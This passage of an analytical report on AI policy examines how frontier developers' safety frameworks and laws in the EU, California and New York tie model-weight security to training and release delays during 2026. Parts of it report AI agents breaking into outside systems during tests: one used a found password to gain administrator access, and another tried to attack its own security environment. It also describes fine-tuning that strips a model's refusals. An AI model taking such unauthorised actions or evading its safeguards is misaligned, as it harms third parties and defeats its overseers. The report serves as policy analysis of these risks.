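The levels also apply at different stages. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to reduce the risks of a High model sufficiently before deploying it. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". A company could therefore satisfy the High rule, but not the Critical one, by keeping its model private.

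*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 text, notes that security controls are required once a model reaches High capability in biology, whether or not it is deployed externally, while misuse safeguards apply only to external deployment. This is sensible, because weights can be stolen before a model is released. OpenAI applied the controls early in at least one case. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, it outlined additional security controls along with its other preparations.

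The framework is less clear about which attackers these controls should stop. The same review criticises the framework's security appendix for consisting mostly of themes such as "Zero Trust", which means checking every request, even those from inside the network. OpenAI sets no target comparable to SL3 or SL4. An outsider could check whether the company had adopted the listed practices, but not whether they were good enough to keep out a state agency.

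In 2025 OpenAI had also not settled how it would respond to a model at the Critical level. It wrote that it would halt further development of such a model until it had worked out what safeguards and security the level required. On paper this was the strictest rule of any large developer, though OpenAI itself would decide what was adequate and so when the halt could end. The question became practical on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks.

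At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require. The company's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any relaxation publicly. Anthropic had also warned that it might revise its commitments if competitors made no similar ones, and it used much the same reasoning when it rewrote them ten months later.

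By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company attributed its new urgency to the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's cyber abilities, neither of which was a theft of weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes one safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. To contain its frontier models, OpenAI now also trains them without live internet access. A cluster with no route to the internet is also harder to steal weights from.

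### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind ties security to capability more directly than its competitors. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND's SL2 for models that could substantially help people carry out biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that have sharply accelerated AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Companies can require different defences for the same weapons-related ability. At SL2, Google would aim to stop professional opportunists, while Anthropic's ASL-3 is meant to stop organised criminals and corporate spies as well.

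Google presents these levels as recommendations for the whole field and warns that security at one company achieves much less if others don't follow. When a model reaches one of its thresholds, Google reviews the model's safety before releasing it outside the company. In 2025 it extended this review to large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced research abilities. Google could hold a model back after either review, but the framework does not require it to stop training if the recommended security level is not in place.

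Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 set out two levels of risk. If a model would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, Meta would restrict access to a core research team, protect the model against theft and not release it. If the model would uniquely enable the catastrophe, Meta would stop development, limit access to a few experts and prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta did not specify how strong an attacker its defences should withstand, and "commercially practicable" gives it wide discretion. Zuckerberg gave the company's independent directors power over release criteria in August 2026, so the framework may not reflect what Meta would do now.

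xAI took the opposite approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It named an attacker but no capability that would trigger the duty. The company wrote that its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. That is a claim about existing defences, and it commits xAI to nothing if the claim turns out to be false.

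### Europe: a duty that can stop a release

GovAI notes that company frameworks like these served as a foundation for later laws. Several of those laws mainly require companies to write a framework. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has gone further by requiring companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in the EU to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

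The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can show that it complies. Each signatory must define which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and outside attackers without state backing. The code lists measures such as encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every device that stores them, vetting staff and having outsiders test the defences. The duty to protect the weights lasts until the company publishes or securely deletes them. It does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anybody can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

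Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. By signing, Anthropic accepted a duty to consider insiders, two months after it had excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3. The two positions may be compatible, because the code does not specify how sophisticated an insider the defences must withstand.

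Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and those risks include theft. The company judges first, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act by requiring a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or by fining it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European law can therefore delay a release because of poor weight security. It has less control over training because it applies only to companies that put a model on the EU market.

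### California and New York: disclosure

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to put reasonable protections against unauthorised access in place before training. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders.

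SB 53 also requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law could therefore delay a model if the company had promised to wait for some level of security. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can amend the framework as long as it publishes its reasons.

This gives companies a motive to keep their legally binding documents less demanding than their voluntary ones. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. In a list that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document published in May, explains how the company's practices align with California's law and the EU code. It states that risk assessment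 "may take place throughout a model’s lifecycle", which does not commit OpenAI to doing it.

SB 53 does not require companies to report every theft of model weights to the state. They must report "critical safety incidents", but unauthorised access to weights or their exfiltration counts as one only if it results in death or injury. An intelligence service that secretly copied a model would probably cause neither, at least at first.

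New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it counted the theft or escape of weights as a reportable incident. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law now mainly requires companies to publish and follow a safety framework and to report incidents, generally within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

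### The export rule and Amodei's proposal

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models to much of the world. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, unless their weights were public. It also set security conditions for storing controlled weights abroad.

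The rule could have delayed the opening of a foreign data centre, but it didn't restrict training in the United States or foreign customers' use of a model hosted there. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Export controls became an issue again in 2026 over Claude Fable 5.

No American law now requires a company to secure its weights before training a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one in November 2026. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI and control over the pace of development. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that companies would have to assess security before training a new frontier model or using it internally,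 and that regulators could block either step. Calvin had criticised an earlier draft bill from Anthropic for making it extremely hard for the federal government to block anything.

Anthropic raised the security standard it requires before training its own next model. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. The wait is meant to slow self-improvement, not to protect the weights.

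### Which stage each rule blocks

| Rule | Trigger for the security duty | Attackers to stop | Stage it can block | If security is not ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 (replaced February 2026) | Help with known weapons; automated junior research | Criminals, corporate spies, ordinary insiders | Training and all deployment | Interim measures; otherwise withdraw the model, delete the weights or pause training |
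| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Help with known or new weapons; automated research | At least those covered by ASL-3; SL4 only as advice to the industry | Training and all deployment, but only in two competitive situations | Delay in those situations; otherwise Anthropic decides |
| OpenAI, High | High capability in a tracked area | Not specified | Deployment | Leaders withhold the model until safeguards suffice |
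| OpenAI, Critical | Critical capability in a tracked area | Not specified | Further development and deployment | The 2025 text halts development until OpenAI defines adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help with attacks; accelerated or automated AI research | SL2 to SL4, depending on the ability | Public release; large internal deployment for advanced research abilities | Google reviews the risk and decides |
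| Meta, February 2025 | Significant or unique help with a catastrophe | Not specified | Release; development at the higher level | Withhold the model or stop development |
| xAI, August 2025 | None | Motivated attackers without state backing | None because of weight security | Not specified |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Chosen by the company; must include outsiders and insiders | Release in the EU; under the code, also development and use | Commission can fine the company or restrict the model |
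| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ calculations; revenue above $500 million | Chosen by the company | None directly | Fine for breaking the company's own published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Chosen by the company | None directly | Fine |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Closed weights above 10²⁶ calculations | Foreign recipients without a licence | Transfer of weights abroad | No licence |

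## Which delays of 2026 were due to weight security?

Theft of weights was a main stated reason for only one of the major delays of 2026. In November, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, partly to protect the weights better. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Weight protection was also a smaller reason for OpenAI's decision in August to pause some internal work on its model Astra. Developers held models back from the public for other reasons, mostly fear that customers would use the models to break into computers or that the models would do so without being asked.

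### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave access only to selected partners, which delayed the model's public release. In June, Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview had shown that leading models "pose very real risks to cybersecurity" and could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. He was describing the harm people could do with the model.

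The delay lasted about two months or about four, depending on when one starts counting. Anthropic announced the model in April and launched two models of the same class, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. But according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months as a result.

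According to Tech Trenches, the outsiders who allegedly used Mythos without authorisation gained access to it on the day of the announcement, but nobody is publicly known to have copied its weights.

### Government limits on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June, US export controls led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak. The suspension was probably not due to weight security, because a jailbreak doesn't give anyone a copy of the model, and hardening the servers would not prevent one. The use of export controls may still suggest some concern about weights, as with the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

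The government also placed limits on GPT-5.6, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra. OpenAI's statements can't establish the government's reason, but it was probably concern about misuse. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, at the High level for cyberattacks. OpenAI says it improved Sol's safeguards by adding classifiers to detect hacking requests and using automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks.

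### The Hugging Face breach and the training pauses

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI acknowledged the breach on 21 July, about a week after Hugging Face detected it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, by its own account to contain its models, not to protect their weights from theft. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand its monitoring and strengthen the models' alignment (how closely their behaviour matches what people intend). The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had no part in the breach. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards it was using for customers at the time would have prevented the breach.

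Some training stopped for longer than two weeks. OpenAI held back larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra while it set stricter requirements for the systems they would run on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds, so a model learning to use computers may have access to live tools throughout training. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

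The isolation may have improved OpenAI's weight security as well, but that doesn't make theft the cause of the pause.

### Astra and the missing weight protections

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with stricter controls for its more capable models. These included isolated testing environments, limits on network and tool access, more monitoring, and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". OpenAI paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

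Inadequate weight protection could stop work on Astra inside OpenAI. This is the clearest sign in the company's public account that weight security delayed anything. OpenAI had good reason to worry, since a thief with Astra's weights would have a powerful tool for finding unknown software flaws.

But weight protection was only one of the controls OpenAI listed. OpenAI did not say which activities it had paused, how long each pause lasted or which controls each activity lacked. A team might have had to stop because it kept weights on a poorly protected machine, or because nobody was monitoring what its agents did. "Internal activities" could also mean training, testing or everyday use by staff.

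On 1 September, OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it tested protections against "cyber misuse and unauthorized model actions". It did not mention theft in its explanation. It said its safeguards had to cover two routes to serious harm: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. The second danger, it said, also applied during internal development.

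The first route probably does not include theft, even though a thief would be a malicious person using the model, because the safeguards OpenAI describes would do little to hinder a thief with a private copy. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more requests, improved the classifiers that look for dangerous conversations and applied stricter limits to high-risk accounts.

OpenAI's test results also fit its stated reasons for the delay. In tests with prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share not refused fell by about four-fifths. OpenAI also used very difficult hacking tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never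 did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they may not cover everything that real attackers would try. It published no comparable figures on how much harder the weights had become to steal.

Weight security was a stated condition for some internal work in August, but OpenAI did not give it as a reason for keeping Astra from the public. That may be because the stronger encryption was in place by September, leaving the misuse safeguards as the last obstacle to release. OpenAI may also have thought it unwise to describe its defences to potential attackers.

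The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The delay may have been shorter or longer than that, because neither post gives OpenAI's original release date for Astra. The company also limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

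OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its planned public release in October. According to KTVU, the company halted the rollout on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model yet, partly because it was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at keeping to what it was authorised to do. If the reports are right, GPT-6.1 Astra had trouble staying within those limits.

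The stated cause was the model's behavior, so stronger protection for its weights would not have solved the problem. The delay had no public end date. Some weeks later, thezvi was already looking ahead to version 6.2 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's finances.

According to KTVU, Anthropic (30 July), Meta (5 August) and Google (18 September) also disclosed that their models had broken into other people's systems during tests, as OpenAI's had. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company suspended some of its pre-release hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments after incidents of this kind. In one case, an early version of a model working on an impossible task found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to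 an outside organisation's system. Anthropic said that a mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet.

### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei described three separate delays at Anthropic:

- Anthropic moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment.
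- It paused the general release of some new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei gave no date for the end of this pause.
- It delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. He did not name the model or say how long this took.

Some press coverage combined the release pause with the six-week training delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model and limiting its use by employees, and that this gave researchers six more weeks to develop protections. But the six weeks apply to a model that Anthropic had not yet begun to pre-train, so it had no weights to release or use. Amodei, quoted in the same article, ties the release pause to the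 misuse classifiers and gives it no fixed length. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports the two decisions separately, and adds that Anthropic would continue smaller-scale research during the training delay.

The release pause was due to concerns about misuse. Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that Anthropic thought more capable models required, and better classifiers would not prevent theft of the weights. The reason for the internal delay is less clear, but monitoring and controls mainly protect against a model acting without authorization.

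The pause also did not cover everything Anthropic was selling. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had continued to release new models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

### How much of the training delay was about theft?

Investors could read about a training delay five weeks before Amodei's essay, in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October for its initial public offering (IPO). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic had put off pre-training a new frontier base model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft of the weights. NDTV adds that the safeguards were also meant to protect other intellectual property.

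This is almost certainly the delay that Amodei later described. If so, headlines saying that Anthropic had halted training were slightly wrong, because on 26 October the run was not due to start until November. The company had postponed it, which is cheaper and simpler than stopping a run halfway through.

In its prospectus, Anthropic attributed the delay to the risk of theft. In November, Amodei added alignment as a reason, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports both as the main purposes. Anthropic may have found more to do once it had decided to wait, or it may have thought that investors would understand the loss of a valuable asset more easily than a flaw in a model's behaviour. In either case, weight security is more likely to have been the original cause, because theft appears in both accounts and alignment only in the later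 one.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that foreign states, hackers working for them and its own insiders might get into its systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It said someone might take a job there under a false identity, or outsiders might pressure an employee to share secrets. These threats include the state operations and sophisticated insiders that Anthropic had left out of its ASL-3 standard in 2025.

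Much of the work that Amodei described would make theft harder. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and that it plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its methods. It is also replacing outside software with its own, which Claude is helping to write. This reduces the risk of someone reaching the weights through a compromised supplier, although code that few outsiders have examined can also have flaws.

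Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said this was typical of what AI-assisted searches were finding across the industry. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Thousands may have been minor settings that no intruder could have used, and one serious flaw close to the weights could have mattered more than all the others. Still, the number suggests that Anthropic had a lot left to fix even though it had met its own ASL-3 standard for more than a year.

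Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Thezvi puts the company's headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September, so 100 people would be roughly 2% of the staff, but a larger share of those who know how to train a frontier model. The reports do not separate the new posts in weight security from those in other safety work.

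Other parts of the plan were about alignment. Anthropic was improving its reinforcement-learning environments and pre-training data. Before adopting major new training methods, it would assess whether they were safe and whether it could monitor the resulting models. The extra time therefore went to both purposes Amodei named. Six weeks is enough to finish clusters that are nearly ready and to review a set of training data, but it is very little time to build defences against a determined state. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

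He also said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, nor had any credible concern that one had occurred. The reason given, as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". His denial is compatible with the break-ins that Anthropic's models had committed during tests, if he meant that none of them was the reason for this delay. There is no public evidence against his account. A company hiding a theft would also deny it, but Anthropic had been listed on the stock exchange for eleven days, and a false denial would have exposed it to lawsuits from shareholders.

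### The sceptics' case

Tech Trenches complained that nobody outside Anthropic could check the training delay, because outsiders had not seen the original November date and would not see when training began, and Anthropic alone would decide when its security was good enough. Tech Trenches still believed Anthropic had postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

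Outsiders may soon be better able to check. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that AI companies are giving evaluators everything that phrase implies, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property. But the start date of a training run reveals much less than the method, so Anthropic could let an evaluator confirm the date with little risk to its intellectual property.

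The sceptics also suspect that the warnings are publicity. Tech Trenches traces warnings like Amodei's back to 2019, when OpenAI called GPT-2, built by a research team he led, too dangerous to release in full. It found that each new warning from Anthropic in 2026 came shortly before or after a product launch or a step towards the share sale. Amodei published his first essay on slowing down on 12 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. Fable 5.2 came out ten days before the shares began trading on 19 November, and the second essay followed eleven days after that. The author admits he can't prove that anyone planned this timing. Anthropic was releasing models and raising money so often that autumn that almost any announcement would have fallen near one or the other.

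WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, to $106.45, but this does not settle the matter. Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so some funds had to buy the shares whatever Amodei had written. Publicity is also a poor explanation for the first disclosure, because Anthropic put it among the risk factors in its prospectus, where it warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and reduce its revenue.

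Anthropic still released the products that brought in money that autumn, so the delay would hurt it only when its next generation of models came out later than planned. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and generally lead Chinese models by six to twelve months. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in a six-week delay.

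A delay loses more progress when research is moving faster. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that rate, six weeks of delay in late 2026 would lose as much progress as about twelve weeks at the earlier speed, with a range of eight to eighteen. This is an upper estimate, since Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay and could use what it learned to improve the later run.

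Another commercial explanation is a shortage of computing power. A larger model needs more computing power for each answer, so a company short of chips might offer its best model to only a few partners and say it was doing so out of caution. This could apply to Mythos Preview and to the pause in general releases. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, according to thezvi, but data centres take time to build, and thezvi expected the company to need more computing power than the roughly $800 billion worth it had already committed to buy.

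Serving costs and safety could both have been reasons for limiting access. The best test is what ends the pause. Amodei said that release depended on better classifiers, so a sudden release when new chips arrived, without better classifiers, would support the sceptics who point to serving costs. Serving costs explain the training delay less well, because a model that has not been trained has no customers to serve. Postponing a large training run might free some chips to serve customers of existing models, but it is not publicly known whether Anthropic used them that way.

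Theft could explain the training delay even if Anthropic acted only out of commercial interest. A company whose weights are stolen loses its most valuable property, whereas much of the harm from customers misusing a model falls on other people, so the company may act on misuse only out of conscience or because a regulator requires it. A purely selfish Anthropic might therefore have postponed the run for the same reason it gave investors in October, especially if the next model was going to be worth much more than the last.

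Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, called Amodei's September proposal for slowing the industry unrealistic, according to Tech Trenches. But in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, he accepts that Mythos and Fable may well be better than earlier models at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that the cautious rollout was justified. He based this partly on his own impression of Fable, which he found so good that rival models felt small in comparison.

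Thezvi criticises the company from the opposite direction. He took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and thought it played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The training delay doesn't quite contradict him. Anthropic chose to wait without asking its rivals to do the same, but only for a limited time and for a purpose that also protected its own business. Amodei still called a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

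His proposed legislation would go further than anything Anthropic has done alone. Business Today reports that he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, compared with the 14 days Anthropic is trying out. Work on security and alignment could begin as soon as the company approved the model for internal use. Tech Trenches objects that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford such waits much more easily than a smaller one trying to catch up.

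### Stage and cause

Six of the year's delays and restrictions affected public release. Developers chose four of them (Mythos Preview, Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's later pause) and did not cite weight theft as a reason for any of the four. The government imposed the other two, one over a jailbreak and the other probably over misuse as well. The table lists a delay more than once if the developer gave more than one reason.

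| Stage delayed | Theft of weights | Misuse by customers | Unauthorised actions by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic's next model: at least six weeks, from November to January | None | Some OpenAI frontier training: two weeks, with one large run on hold until 28 August; Anthropic's riskier reinforcement-learning environments: temporary pause; Anthropic's next model, through the work on alignment |
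| Internal work and deployment | Some work on Astra: from 7 August, length not stated; weight protection was one of several missing controls | None | Some work on Astra, through the missing monitoring and isolation; an unnamed Anthropic model: length not stated |
| Public release | None | Claude Mythos Preview: about four months by Amodei's count; Claude Fable 5: suspended in June; GPT-5.6: government limits, probable cause; Astra: several weeks; some Anthropic models: until the classifiers improve | Astra: several weeks; GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved on 28 September |

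## Does the impossibility of recall slow open-weight releases?

All the major public releases that developers delayed in 2026 were of hosted models, which a company can still correct or withdraw after launch. Nobody can withdraw published weights, and OpenAI has twice delayed publishing them because people might misuse them. It took nine months to release all of GPT-2 in 2019, and in 2025 it postponed gpt-oss by about three weeks for more safety tests. Both times, other developers published comparable models while OpenAI waited.

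### Why the testing has to come first

Nobody needs to steal a model's weights once they are published, but users can also keep the old version and avoid any safeguard the developer adds later. The developer therefore has to find faults before publication that a host could fix after launch. It also has to consider how other people will fine-tune the model. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study by OpenAI researchers (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That figure is of little use when users can remove the refusals.

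### GPT-2 and its imitators

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. It published the model's four sizes from smallest to largest: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

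*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI gave four academic institutions early access to GPT-2. OpenAI either sent them the model under a legal agreement that banned them from passing it on, or let them request text through a secure interface. It recognised that each additional partner made a hack or leak more likely. One partner, the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist movements and found that the text it generated was mostly consistent with each movement's ideology.

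OpenAI also watched public forums and found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the talk had died down by mid-May. OpenAI admitted it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

Meanwhile, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling set out to replicate the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI was withholding. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimate in *OpenGPT-2* that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google donated. They adapted the code of Grover, an existing model, and their model matched GPT-2 fairly closely on most of the standard text collections they tried. They published their weights in August, more than two months before OpenAI did. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated the model but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers.

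The Brown group tried several times to reach OpenAI without success, and OpenAI complained that it could seldom find out how far attempts to replicate GPT-2 had got.

OpenAI's nine-month delay thus kept a full-sized model from the public for only about six months. OpenAI saw no significant move towards misuse of language models in that time. The Brown model had been public since August without visible harm, so GPT-2 was probably never very dangerous, though the staged release may instead have given people time to prepare. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy could not work for long once OpenAI had described the model and published a small version.

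### Two postponements of gpt-oss

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 31 March 2025 that the company would publish the weights of a reasoning model within the year. ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again* called it OpenAI's first open-weight model since GPT-2.

OpenAI delayed its open-weight model twice in 2025, and Sam Altman cited the impossibility of recall only for the second delay. In June, he said OpenAI needed more time because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025). OpenAI's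 Aidan Clark added that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning retired from service, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI published two gpt-oss models on 5 August.

OpenAI does seem to have used some of the three weeks for safety tests. Its own biology tests include two rival open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Moonshot published Kimi K2 on the day of Altman's post, so OpenAI must have run those comparisons during the delay. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, finished its outside tests before either model came out. A strong new competitor may also have given OpenAI a commercial reason to wait.

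### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. They called this malicious fine-tuning and did it mainly by reinforcement learning.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it for dangerous work in two fields:

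- For biology, they gave it a web browser and many sets of specialist questions. It was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had OpenAI's o3 model insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.
- For hacking, they gave it 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden text. The model could use a terminal and the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained the solutions.

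They compared the results with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its High level in both fields. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from the hosted model with clever prompts.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge for making biological weapons | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
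| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About equal | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
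| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

The training made the most difference on questions the original model had refused to answer. On the long questions about biological threats, the model's score rose from about 0% to above the experts' 20%. The trained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The training barely improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the trained model didn't try to use the web in 74% of its attempts. It often failed because it managed its time poorly or stopped early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of the challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but on a live system somebody would probably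 notice.

These results helped persuade OpenAI to publish the model. They were reassuring only because o3 was below the High level, and the margin may have been small, since OpenAI had treated another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology that July. The weights will also still be available in later years, when attackers will have better methods and more data. Wallace and colleagues conceded that their training data was limited and that more elaborate software around the model might have improved its scores.

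OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, so its comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the danger. But it also warned against judging each release only by what it adds, because a series of small steps could bring open models to the High or Critical level without any single release looking like a large jump.

### Can safeguards resist removal?

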